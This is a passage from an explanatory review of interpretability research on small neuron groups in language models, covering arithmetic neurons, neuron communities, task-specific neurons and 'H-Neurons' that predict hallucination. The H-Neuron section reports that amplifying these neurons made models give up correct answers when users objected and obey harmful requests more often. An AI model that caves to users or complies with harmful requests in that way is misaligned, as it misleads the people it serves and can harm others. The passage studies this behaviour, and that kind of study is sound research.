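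They also measured faithfulness using the correct answer's score divided by the highest score of any answer, so a faithfulness near 1 does not mean near-perfect accuracy. If the correct answer scores 19 and a wrong one scores 20, the ratio is 0.95 even though the model gets the problem wrong.

### Twenty-eight neurons that add

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What is six months after August?" by first adding six and eight to get 14, then converting 14 into February. The same 28 neurons in layer 18 help compute the sum for questions about months, weekdays and hours, and for ordinary addition.

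To find the neurons, the researchers trained a set of directions in the running representation so that copying the activity along these directions from one addition prompt to another also transferred the sum. They then selected the neurons whose value vectors pointed strongly enough in those directions, which gave 28 neurons, or 0.2% of the layer. Separate searches for the other three tasks found only neurons from this set, except for one extra neuron in the hours task.

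In another experiment, they copied the activity from a question about months into an unrelated addition prompt. The model then gave the sum implied by the months question, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never answered with a month. With activity from "six months after August", for example, it would answer 14 (6 + 8) or 114.

Feucht and colleagues tested whether the 28 activations were necessary by setting them to zero, and whether they were sufficient by setting all the other activations in layer 18 to zero. The results for the first three tasks cover questions that go forward by at most one full cycle, such as 12 months.

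| Task | Intact model | Without the 28 neurons | Only the 28 neurons in layer 18 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |

The neurons fall into groups with different periods. A neuron with period 10 has a similar activation for sums of 2, 12 and 22, and one with period 5 has a similar activation for 2, 7 and 12. Each group writes to its own plane in the running representation. The neurons' value vectors point in different directions on that plane, and each neuron's activation scales its vector. The scaled vectors combine into one whose angle gives the remainder when the sum is divided by the group's period.

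For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22. With a period of 5, the remainder is 2, so the arrow should be two fifths of the way around the circle, at 144°.

| Period | Remainder of 22 | Angle | Sums up to 100 that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0° | All even numbers |
| 5 | 2 | 144° | 2, 7, 12, 17, 22, 27 and so on |
| 10 | 2 | 72° | 2, 12, 22, 32 and so on |
| 20 | 2 | 36° | 2, 22, 42, 62, 82 |
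| 50 | 22 | 158° | 22, 72 |

Only 22 matches every row and is a plausible sum for a question about hours. The activations that Feucht and colleagues plotted for this prompt lie at roughly the right angles for periods 2, 5, 10 and 20.

In principle, a single clock with a period of 100 could tell all these sums apart, but neighbouring numbers would be less than 4° apart. The shorter periods separate neighbouring numbers more clearly. Removing just the two neurons with period 2 shifted probability to neighbouring answers of the opposite parity.

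The gated design helps a neuron combine two numbers. In questions about hours, the gate of neuron 8887 responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and its linear input responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by five. Their product is large when the question asks what time it is six hours after 15:00, because both conditions hold. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, the gate responds to one number and the linear input to the other for the three calendar and clock tasks, but none do this for ordinary addition.

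### Why 28 neurons are not enough to add

The sufficiency test ablates neurons only in layer 18. Attention still brings the two numbers to the last position, and later layers still turn the sum into a word or number. The 28 neurons are therefore nearly sufficient for that layer's part of the task, whereas Nikankin and colleagues' 3,200 neurons had to account for 16 layers. This probably explains most of the difference between the two counts, although the studies also used different versions of Llama and different tests.

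The two descriptions of arithmetic are also compatible. A neuron that responds to every fifth number follows a rule of thumb on its own and can also form part of a clock with other neurons. Nikankin and colleagues regard such periodic features as part of a larger collection of rules. Feucht and colleagues show that the periodic neurons in one layer are organised well enough to compute most sums.

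The 28 neurons passed the sufficiency test for most wordings but failed it for "My flight is in six hours. What time is my flight?" The intact model's accuracy on this question was 39.5%. It fell to 23.0% without the 28 neurons and to 20.3% when they were the only active neurons in the layer.

Feucht and colleagues chose the cutoff for selecting neurons by eye. Most of the added errors involved large numbers, so they suspect that the cutoff excluded some neurons with long periods. But a different method gives their selection partly independent support. Shilov and colleagues ranked neurons by a simple gradient score on arithmetic prompts, and the top 40 included between 60.7% and 93.3% of the neurons Feucht and colleagues had found.

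### Symbols, word problems and code

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, July 2026) tested whether Llama-3 models use the same neurons when a calculation appears as symbols, a word problem or Python code. They first used attribution patching to choose 2,000 candidate neurons per layer. They then replaced each candidate's activation with its value from another problem and ranked the candidates again by the actual effect.

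The three formats shared many of the highest-ranked neurons. The overlap peaked at 50 to 100 neurons per layer and fell as the researchers added lower-ranked ones. For addition and subtraction in Llama-3-8B, the shared neurons achieved nearly full faithfulness at about 100 to 500 neurons per layer, which could total as many as 8,000 across the 16 layers tested. Multiplication and division needed more neurons. Removing the shared neurons quickly damaged performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. As in the other arithmetic studies, attention and the earlier layers stayed intact.

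Naganna and colleagues then looked at problems that the model solved in one format but not in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

They conclude that the failures come from different activations in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. The transfer is weaker evidence for this than it seems. These neurons help write the answer, and their value vectors are the same in every format, so copying their activations from a successful run largely copies the answer. The mistake could have happened earlier, such as when the model extracted the numbers from a word problem. The overlap and the ablations are better evidence that the formats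 share neurons.

The shared neurons don't always have exactly the same role in every format. Naganna and colleagues sorted them by type of rule, such as ranges and remainders, and allowed a neuron to have several types. For addition, 53.9% of the neurons had the same types in all three formats, but the average over the four operations was only 30.6%.

Elhelo and colleagues found almost separate sets of components for the same fact in different question formats. Part of the contrast with arithmetic probably comes from the methods, since their training penalised components shared by several formats. The tasks also differ. Every arithmetic prompt ends just before a number, so the final steps can be the same in all three formats, whereas open questions, multiple-choice questions and true-or-false statements require different kinds of answer.

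## How widely small neuron groups explain behaviour

Agreement and arithmetic are simple, common and easy to score, so they may be unusually good candidates for a small circuit. Three studies from 2026 looked more widely. Shilov and colleagues searched ten million prompts for recurring groups of neurons, without choosing any task in advance. Li and Subramani found that examples of one task mostly don't depend on the same neurons. Han, Andreas and colleagues compared 46 tasks in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) and found that even different tasks share important neurons if they call for the same kind of thinking. These last two findings can both be true, although it seems odd that two tasks could share neurons when two examples of one task hardly do.

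### Searching without a chosen task

Most of Shilov and colleagues' prompts came from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. For each prompt, they scored the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B at the last token. The score is the neuron's activation times the gradient of the log probability of the model's top next word, ignoring the sign. They then built the groups, which they call communities, in four steps:

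1. For each prompt, list the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers.
2. Link two neurons if they appear in the same prompt's lists far more often than chance predicts.
3. Run an algorithm that divides this network into groups of strongly linked neurons. Repeat it with six settings, which give groups of different sizes, and discard any group of more than 128 neurons.
4. Test the groups on another ten million prompts.

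Step 2 has to correct for how often each neuron appears, because two neurons that each appear on many prompts will often appear together by chance. If two neurons each appear on 10,000 of the ten million prompts, chance alone would put them together on about 10,000 × 10,000 / 10,000,000 = 10 prompts, with a typical variation of about 3. If they appear together on 50, the excess of 40 is about 13 times the typical variation, which meets the minimum of 8 times that Shilov and colleagues required.

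The tests in step 4 measure how far an ablation moves the model's predictions, using the KL divergence:

KL = Σ P(word) × log(P(word) / Q(word))

where P is the intact model's probability for a word and Q is its probability after the ablation. The result is 0 if nothing changes. Removing the toy Dublin neuron from the first section lowers Dublin from 88% to 27% and raises London from 12% to 73%, so

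KL = 0.88 × log(0.88/0.27) + 0.12 × log(0.12/0.73) = 0.82

A group counts as necessary on a prompt if removing it gives a KL of at least 0.7, so the toy neuron would pass. Removing almost all the neurons in the same layers must also give at least 0.7, which confirms that those layers matter for the prompt. The group counts as sufficient if removing the other neurons in those layers gives a KL of at most 0.2. This limit is fairly lenient, since a fall in Dublin's probability from 88% to 60% would give a KL of only 0.19.

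In both tests that empty a layer, Shilov and colleagues kept the 17 neurons they call "always on", which rank highly on more than a fifth of all prompts.

### Six neurons for "an"

One group passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in the article "an". Shilov and colleagues focused on six of its neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. These neurons promote words that start with a vowel.

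Almost every prompt on which the group passed ended in "an", but that doesn't show how many "an" prompts depend on the group. To find out, the researchers drew 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the group had passed on them, and ablated neurons only in the six layers. Before the ablation, the model's top word had an average probability of 57%.

| Neurons left active in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top word's probability |
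|---|---|---|
| All except the six | 4.99 | 42 points |
| Only the four "always on" neurons | 3.15 | 38 points |
| The six and the four "always on" neurons | 0.053 | 8 points |

Removing six random neurons changed almost nothing. So on most "an" prompts, six specific neurons can replace nearly all of the 86,016 in those layers. Removing only those six did slightly more damage than removing almost all the neurons, perhaps because the remaining neurons still promote words that don't fit after "an".

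After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model gives "essential" a probability of 75%. Without the group, its top word is "crucial", at 33%. "Crucial" fits the meaning but can't follow "an" because it starts with a consonant, so other parts of the model must work out what kind of word the sentence needs. The group hardly matters on a few prompts, such as "to give you an", where the model can predict "example" from the phrase alone.

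### Redundant votes

To see how each of the six neurons contributes, the researchers tested all 64 combinations on 100 prompts. They switched off every other neuron in the six layers except the "always on" ones. The average KL divergence was 4.56 with none of the six active and 0.06 with all six active.

The layer-14 neuron is the strongest, lowering the KL to 0.68 alone. Adding the layer-5 neuron lowers it to 0.07, about as good as the whole group. But removing any single neuron from the group, including the layer-14 one, leaves the KL between 0.06 and 0.07. Removing the layer-5 and layer-14 neurons together raises it to 0.65, and also removing the layer-12 neuron raises it to 2.20.

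Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. Each neuron pushes the model towards vowel-initial words, some more strongly than others, and several different combinations are strong enough. Someone who removed one neuron at a time would conclude that none of the six matters. Chen and colleagues' pairs of knowledge neurons behaved the same way, and the plural neuron in BERT that Niu and colleagues suppressed on its own might too.

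Some groups have no redundant neurons. For example, one group of seven neurons helps the model repeat a name from earlier in the text. Removing one of them, neuron 6134 in layer 23, raises the average KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### One prompt in ten

The search found thousands of groups that passed the tests. These are some of them:

| What the group does | Neurons | End of the prompt | Intact model | Without the group |
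|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses "is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there" | are (100%) | is (65%) |
| Promotes the phrase "each other" | 6 | "farmers often come together to help" | each (81%) | their (67%) |
| Holds back the word "fraction" | 2 | "we could conceivably give" | fractions (21%) | fractions (74%) |
| Multiplies | 42 | "799 = 17 x" | 47 (100%) | 43 (51%) |

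At least one group passed all three tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of the held-out prompts. On 8.7% of prompts, a single group passed across at least four layers together, and on 3.3% across at least twelve. Groups of at most 16 neurons were enough to cover 6.7% of prompts in at least one layer.

Some of this coverage is due to chance. In a smaller run with a million prompts, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between groups, keeping each group's size and layers. The shuffled groups covered 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. A shuffled group can still pass by chance because it may contain one neuron that matters a great deal in its layer, and because the researchers test each group on several selections of its layers. They report no shuffled figure for the stricter counts of four and twelve layers.

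Calling these prompts "explained" also overstates the result, because a group that passes in one layer accounts only for what that layer's neurons do at the last token. The test leaves attention, the other 31 feed-forward layers and all computation at earlier tokens intact, and these may produce most of the behaviour. Even a group that passes in twelve layers leaves the other twenty unexplained.

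The true figure could be higher than 10.3%, because the search can miss a group if too few prompts use it, if the scores rank its neurons too low, or if the algorithm splits them into separate groups. At any one setting, each neuron can belong to only one group, even if it takes part in several behaviours. The researchers also left out the last two layers and looked only at the final token, so they could not find a circuit whose neurons process two numbers at earlier positions.

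Few of the groups have much to do with facts. Shilov and colleagues had a language model sort 5,281 groups from one setting by function. It assigned 42.3% to common phrases and only 3.7% to retrieval and computation, a class that includes arithmetic and copying as well as recalling facts. The retrieval and computation groups covered 2.9% of the prompts that the sorted groups explained. That is less than 0.2% of all prompts, since the groups from that setting covered under 6%. This is partly because the next word of ordinary text seldom depends on a fact, and the researchers warn that the labels may be wrong. Still, a search over ten million prompts found small groups mainly for wording, formatting and grammar.

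### One task, different neurons

Unlike Shilov and colleagues, who started from neurons that recur, Li and Subramani started from tasks and measured how much recurs. They used five models of 2.6 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, true-or-false logic, picking an object's colour from a passage, two sets of science questions, and indirect-object identification. In the last task, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

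A task's recurring set contains the neurons that rank in the top 10% on at least half of its 1,000 examples. Reuse is the share of an example's top 10% that belongs to this set. Median reuse was 3.9% for neurons (about 940 out of 24,000) and 88.6% for whole components.

A reuse rate of 3.9% is low, but higher than chance would produce. If each selection were a random 10% of neurons, a typical neuron would appear in about 100 of the 1,000 selections, and practically none would appear in 500 or more.

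The fixed 10% is a more serious concern because it selects so many neurons, 24,000 per example. If an example depended on only 200 of them, the other 23,800 would be irrelevant and could easily differ from one example to the next. Smaller selections don't remove the problem. With the top 1% in Gemma-2-2B, or about 2,400 neurons per example, roughly 350 neurons recurred for addition and only 37 for the harder set of science questions.

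High reuse is also less impressive for components than it sounds. Gemma-2-2B has 234 components, so the top 10% is 24 of them. For addition, nearly all of the 24 were feed-forward layers. The model has only 26 of these layers, so any two selections like this must share most of their members, whether they come from two examples or two tasks.

### Specific but inconsistent

To test specificity, Li and Subramani removed a task's recurring set and measured accuracy on 200 new examples:

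specificity gap = drop from removing the task's own set − average drop from removing the other five tasks' sets

If removing a task's own set lowers its accuracy by 60 points and removing another task's set lowers it by 25 on average, the gap is 35 points. The average gap was 29.4 points for neurons and 0.7 for components. Replacing the neurons' activations with averages instead of zeros widened the gap for neurons to 36.1 points.

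Indirect-object identification was the exception, since removing its recurring neurons left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani offer an explanation based on sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B. Removing the 256 recurring features also had no effect, but removing each example's own top 10% of features made the correct name far less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that identify the correct name, such as "Mary", change from one example to the next.

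This is plausible, but each example's own top 10% contains 1,000 to 3,000 features, and removing that many could ruin almost any prediction. Neurons may also be the wrong components to study for this task, since Li and Subramani cite an earlier circuit for it in GPT-2 Small that consisted entirely of attention heads.

The two attribution methods, RelP and one based on integrated gradients, selected very different parts. For the same task, their recurring sets of components had an overlap of only 0.23 (shared units divided by all units in either set), less than the 0.56 overlap between two different tasks under integrated gradients alone. For neurons, the two methods' sets had an overlap of 0.16. This is still more than most pairs of different tasks have, so the neuron sets do carry some information about the task, but neither method's list can be taken as the neurons for addition. Both methods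 showed the same main pattern. With RelP, reuse was 4.5% for neurons and 78.4% for components, and the specificity gaps were 26.8 and 5.4 points respectively.

In Gemma-2-2B, sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neurons, although they are meant to separate meanings that a single neuron mixes together and so might have combined the advantages of neurons and components. This result fits Arora and colleagues' finding that circuits made of neurons are about as sparse as circuits made of features. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, with most of the difference coming from addition, while reuse for components was at least 91% on every task. The specificity gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. However, the recurring sets of features were about a tenth the size, averaging 226 features against 2,242 neurons.

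### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues studied six much larger models, with 24 to 123 billion weights. Their tasks cover four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning (such as whether a rubber duck floats) and social reasoning (such as how someone feels after losing). They chose these domains because each corresponds to a separate network in the human brain.

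Each problem has an alternative with a different answer, such as "130 − 129 =" for "132 − 129 =". The researchers used attribution patching to score each neuron on each pair, summed the scores over the whole task, and kept the top 0.1% of neurons. This gave between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons per task, depending on the model.

The average overlap was 12.9% between two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. With 2,000 neurons per task, that is about 460 shared neurons within a domain and 120 across domains, while two random sets of that size would typically share two. Even within a domain, over three quarters of a task's top neurons are missing from another task's list. When an algorithm sorted the tasks into four clusters by overlap alone, the clusters closely matched the four domains. Wang, Wen and colleagues also found, on a smaller scale, that related tasks had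 similar rankings of skill neurons.

Han and colleagues then tested whether one task's neurons affect another task. They ran the model on a problem from the second task but gave the first task's neurons the activations they have on the alternative problem. If these neurons carry the information that decides the answer, the model should tend to give the alternative problem's answer. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5% when they didn't. They left out the case where both tasks are the same, which would have shown an effect almost automatically.

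| Domain of the neurons | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

For social reasoning, the difference was not statistically significant.

The size of these drops depends heavily on the type of ablation. In Qwen2.5-32B, swapping in the alternative's activations lowered accuracy on formal reasoning by 32.9%, but setting the same neurons to zero lowered it by only 6.2%. For physical reasoning, the figures were 14.9% and 3.7%. Swapping has a larger effect because it adds information that favours the wrong answer, whereas zeroing only removes information. The neurons can therefore steer the answer, but the model keeps most of its accuracy without them. The difference between domains remained with every type of ablation.

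Tasks in the same domain also have similar prompts. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples, and the prompts for most arithmetic tasks end just before a number. Han and colleagues tested whether this similarity could explain the overlap in neurons. They used four measures of similarity, based on the prompts' words and meanings, and all four reproduced the domains less well than the neurons did. Tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons after the researchers adjusted for each measure. But the effect of sharing a domain was only about a third as large after adjusting for the measure of whole-sentence meaning as after adjusting for the others.

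As another check, they ran the same analysis on GPT-2 Small, which fails nearly all the reasoning tasks. Only the division between language and everything else appeared, so the datasets alone don't produce the four domains. But GPT-2 Small is hundreds of times smaller than the other models, so its failure at the tasks may not be the only reason the other divisions didn't appear.

### How both results can be true

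Li and Subramani count how many examples select a neuron, while Han and colleagues add up its scores. Suppose one neuron scores 2 on 300 of a task's 1,000 examples and 0 on the rest, for a total of 600. Thousands of other neurons each score 4 on ten examples and 0 on the rest, for a total of 40 each. The first neuron ranks far above them by total score, and would probably rank first again on a fresh batch of examples. Changing its activation would affect hundreds of answers. But it plays no part in 70% of the examples, so it fails Li and Subramani's requirement that at least half of them select it. The top neurons on any single example may be mostly the rare ones, because they score higher on the few examples where they matter.

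A ranking over a whole task can therefore be stable and identify neurons that influence the answer, even though most examples also rely on neurons that hardly any other example uses. Han and colleagues don't report how many of their top neurons matter on a typical example, so their results don't contradict low reuse. The share of neurons they kept was also a hundredth of Li and Subramani's. When they widened their selection to the top 5%, the overlap within domains fell from 4.3 times the overlap between domains to 1.4 times.

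The two studies agree on specificity. Removing the recurring neurons that Li and Subramani found mostly damaged the task those neurons came from. Only the two sets of science questions, which come from the same benchmark, had a large overlap in neurons.

Adding up scores can hide the fact that several mechanisms are involved. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) showed this in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing two unrelated tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box. Their circuits consist of connections between attention heads and feed-forward layers, not of neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the box task, while the box circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. Averaging the scores over a half-and-half mixture of the tasks gave a circuit that scored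 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. This result alone could suggest that both tasks use one mechanism, but 70% of the circuit's connections came from just one of the two separate circuits.

A circuit can also fail to transfer between variants of the same task. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks, for example by adding a person to the indirect-object sentences, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Circuits worked in both directions in only 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in one direction in 86, and in neither direction in 7.

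Low reuse may therefore come from a few recurring circuits, each for a different kind of prompt, rather than a new one for every example. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement sentences in GPT-2 Small. The circuits fell into two groups according to sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and hardly any between them. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports similar clusters for indirect objects, depending on whether the indirect object comes before or after the subject. If neurons behave this way, a neuron that is essential for a template used in 40% of the examples would never enter Li and Subramani's recurring set.

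### Different parts, same computation

Circuits can also overlap little when the computation is the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had five small Pythia models copy a word from earlier in a sequence, using common words in some runs and rare words in others. They extracted 75 circuits, again made of connections between components. The circuits for common and rare words looked different, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the models copy the two kinds of word in different ways.

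But circuits also differed when the researchers repeated the extraction with words of the same frequency. Connections found only for rare words helped with common words too. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the extraction method picks one of many interchangeable circuits. Their tests can detect a real change in computation, since they found a difference in small models trained to follow two separate rules.

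Redundant voting could have the same effect on neurons. If several of the six "an" neurons are enough on their own, a small difference between two sentences might put one neuron above the cutoff in the first and another in the second, although both neurons do the same job. Li and Subramani's reuse score would count this as inconsistency. To distinguish this redundancy from real inconsistency, someone would have to keep only the neurons selected for one example active in their layers and check whether the model still answers a different example correctly.

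## Testing the methods that select neurons

Li and Subramani's two attribution methods selected mostly different neurons for the same task, yet removing either set harmed that task more than it harmed other tasks. A method can therefore find a set of neurons that works even though other sets may work too. Two lines of research test this directly. One concerns neurons that seem to indicate when a model is giving a false answer. The other concerns memorised text. Researchers can write a text into neurons they choose, then check whether a method finds those neurons.

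### Neurons that predict wrong answers

A language model hallucinates when it gives a plausible but false answer. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons whose activity indicates hallucination. They asked a model each question from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge dataset, ten times. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly, leaving out those where it refused to answer. GPT-4o then marked the words in each response that contained the answer.

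At each token, a neuron's contribution score is

score = |mᵢ| × (length of vᵢ) / (length of the layer's output)

In the two-neuron layer from the section on rank-one editing, the neurons add (1.5, 0) and (0, 1), so the output is (1.5, 1), with length 1.80. Their scores are 1.5/1.80 = 0.83 and 1/1.80 = 0.55. The score measures how much a neuron adds but ignores the direction, so a neuron that promotes "Dublin" gets the same score as one that suppresses it equally strongly.

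Gao and colleagues averaged each neuron's score over the answer's tokens, and separately over the rest of the response. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to output 1 for the answer tokens of a wrong answer and 0 for everything else. The probe gives each neuron a weight θᵢ, and training minimises

prediction error + λ × Σ|θᵢ|

The second term is an L1 penalty, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the "H-Neurons". The value of λ determines how many remain. Gao and colleagues chose the value that maximized the sum of the probe's accuracy and the model's TriviaQA accuracy with the H-Neurons suppressed.

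The resulting sets are tiny. In Llama-3.1-8B, 0.002% of the neurons is about nine. For four of the six models, this table compares the probe's accuracy with that of a probe trained on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Share of neurons | TriviaQA, H-Neurons | TriviaQA, random | BioASQ, H-Neurons | BioASQ, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.010% | 76.9% | 62.0% | 71.0% | 56.0% |
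| Mistral-7B | 0.035% | 78.4% | 61.7% | 75.5% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002% | 70.1% | 56.1% | 66.0% | 52.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.001% | 82.7% | 68.4% | 74.3% | 66.9% |

BioASQ consists of biomedical questions, which the probe was not trained on, so the signal is not limited to trivia. The H-Neurons also did better than random neurons on questions about invented things, such as a medicine that doesn't exist, in every model except Llama-3.1-8B, where they scored 43.1% and random neurons scored 50.6%.

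The random neurons also beat guessing in all these comparisons, so at least some information about wrong answers is available outside the chosen set. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a study of medical questions, varied the number of neurons in the probe. Selected neurons outperformed random ones mainly in sets of fewer than about 50, and the two did equally well with about 300 neurons.

### From detection to control

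To test whether H-Neurons influence behaviour, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by numbers from 0 to 3. They measured how often the model accepted a false premise, followed misleading text, gave up a correct answer when the user objected, or obeyed a harmful request. All four generally became more common as the multiplier increased, though not always smoothly. Gemma-3-4B, for instance, gave in to objections more often at first, then less often. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply, and that hallucination is one result.

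They report no control in which they amplified random neurons, though. Tripling the activations of other neurons might also make a model worse at spotting a false premise or refusing a request. The test with misleading text is also questionable because the model is instructed to answer from the text it is given, so arguably it should follow that text.

Gao and colleagues also argue that H-Neurons arise in pre-training. They applied the same probes to the base models, before instruction tuning, and detection was above chance in all six. The neurons' weights also changed less than average during instruction tuning. On a scale from 0 for the most changed neuron to 1 for the least changed, where 0.5 would be typical, the average H-Neuron was at about 0.97 in Mistral-Small and above 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models. This is good evidence that the signal was already readable in the base model,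 as it was for the skill neurons in RoBERTa. The scaling experiments used only instruction-tuned models, so they don't show that the neurons already controlled compliance before tuning.

### How an L1 penalty chooses

An L1 penalty is a good way to get a small set of useful neurons, but it chooses almost arbitrarily between neurons that carry the same information. Suppose neurons A and B respond to wrong answers in the same way, except that B's contribution scores are 2% higher in one sample of questions. The probe can make identical predictions with A alone, B alone or both:

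| Neurons used | Weight of A | Weight of B | L1 penalty (sum of sizes) | L2 penalty (sum of squares) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 | 16.00 |
| Both | 1.96 | 2.00 | 3.96 | 7.84 |
| B alone | 0 | 3.92 | 3.92 | 15.38 |

The L1 penalty is lowest for B alone, so the probe drops A. Someone reading the result would call B a hallucination neuron and A an ordinary one. If B's scores happened to be 2% lower in another sample, B alone would need a weight of 4.08, and the probe would keep A instead. In either sample, an L2 penalty would be lowest when the probe uses both neurons.

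Zou and Hastie described this weakness of L1 penalties in 2005. It is likely to matter in feed-forward layers because they contain many correlated neurons.

### Nine neurons out of 348,160

In September 2026, Cavus and colleagues retested the H-Neurons claims on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. Each model has 348,160 feed-forward neurons. The researchers trained separate probes on TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine.

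In Gemma, the TriviaQA probe reached an AUROC of 0.811 with only nine neurons. AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance. A probe trained and tested on BioASQ reached 0.974 with eight neurons, and one trained and tested on NQ-Open reached 0.628 with four.

Detection replicated at about the original level. Cavus and colleagues report that it was stronger than in the original study on two of the datasets, but they compare the AUROC's distance from 0.5 with the original's gain in accuracy over random neurons. Comparing the accuracy of the two TriviaQA probes for Gemma is fairer. The retest scored 71.2% on TriviaQA, compared with 76.9% in the original, 78.1% on BioASQ, compared with 71.0%, and 65.3% on NQ-Open, compared with 70.7%. The retest's accuracy is averaged over correct and wrong answers.

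However, the retest may not detect quite the same thing. It counts a refusal as a wrong answer, whereas Gao and colleagues excluded questions the model refused to answer. It also keeps neurons with negative weights, which are more active when the answer is correct.

The evidence for control is much weaker. These are the models' accuracies on 500 questions, averaged over five runs:

| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | MedGemma 4B, BioASQ |
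|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 48.6% |
| Selected neurons set to zero | 47.2% | 47.7% |
| Selected neurons doubled | 49.0% | 46.7% |
| Random neurons from the same layers | 48.2% | 50.4% |

Zeroing the nine selected neurons in Gemma lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, but zeroing random neurons lowered it by 1.4. The difference is one point, or five questions in 500. In MedGemma, zeroing random neurons changed accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as zeroing the selected ones, though in the opposite direction.

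Cavus and colleagues say that the effects are statistically significant and that random neurons don't reproduce them, but their significance test compares zeroing the selected neurons with no intervention. The low p-value in Gemma (below 0.001) therefore shows that zeroing these neurons has an effect, which could be true of many other sets. To show that the selected neurons are special, the test would have to compare zeroing them with zeroing random ones.

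The experiment also provides little evidence about compliance. If zeroing the neurons made the model more cautious, it would refuse more questions, and the retest would record this as a loss of accuracy.

### Replaceable neurons

Three further checks test whether the probe could have selected different neurons. The first looks for unselected neurons whose scores correlate with those of a selected one. The second repeats the selection on bootstrap samples, which are new training sets drawn from the original with some questions repeated and others missing. It measures the overlap between two selections as the number of neurons they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The third trains the probe with an L2 penalty, takes as many of its top-ranked neurons as were originally selected, and counts how many neurons the two sets share.

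| Dataset | Neurons selected | Correlated above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | Overlap between bootstrap samples | Also top-ranked with L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

(The TriviaQA figures come from a separate run that selected ten neurons instead of nine.)

Of the 22 neurons, 19 had a closely related neuron outside the set. Two sets of ten with an overlap of 0.47 share six or seven neurons, so the selection isn't random, but about a third of it depends on which questions are in the sample. Bootstrap samples share many questions, so entirely new ones might well give a lower overlap.

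None of these checks proves that other neurons would serve the same function. A correlation of 0.7 means that one neuron's score accounts for only about half of the variation in the other's. Cavus and colleagues don't report how many randomly chosen neurons have a partner above 0.7. The disagreement with the L2 ranking doesn't show which ranking is better. It is expected when neurons are correlated, because L2 spreads a signal over a whole group and may leave each member with a low rank.

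Their transfer experiments are more convincing. The four neurons of the NQ-Open probe reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, although none of them is among the eight that the BioASQ probe selected. Two sets with no neurons in common can therefore both detect wrong answers to the same questions, though the BioASQ probe does better (0.969 in this run). A simple next step would be to exclude the selected neurons, retrain the probe, and measure how much accuracy it loses.

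The overlaps between datasets are small but far above chance. The TriviaQA and BioASQ probes share four neurons, and one of them, neuron 4146 in layer 16, also appears in the set for MedGemma on BioASQ. It may be one of a group of neurons that carry the signal more consistently than most, but nobody has yet ablated it alone.

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested transfer between more distant subjects. They trained probes on general knowledge, law, finance, school science, moral judgement and computer code, using five models. The probes averaged an AUROC of 0.783 on the subject they were trained on and 0.563 on the others. Even on the same subject, repeating the neuron selection with a different random seed gave an average overlap of only 0.467.

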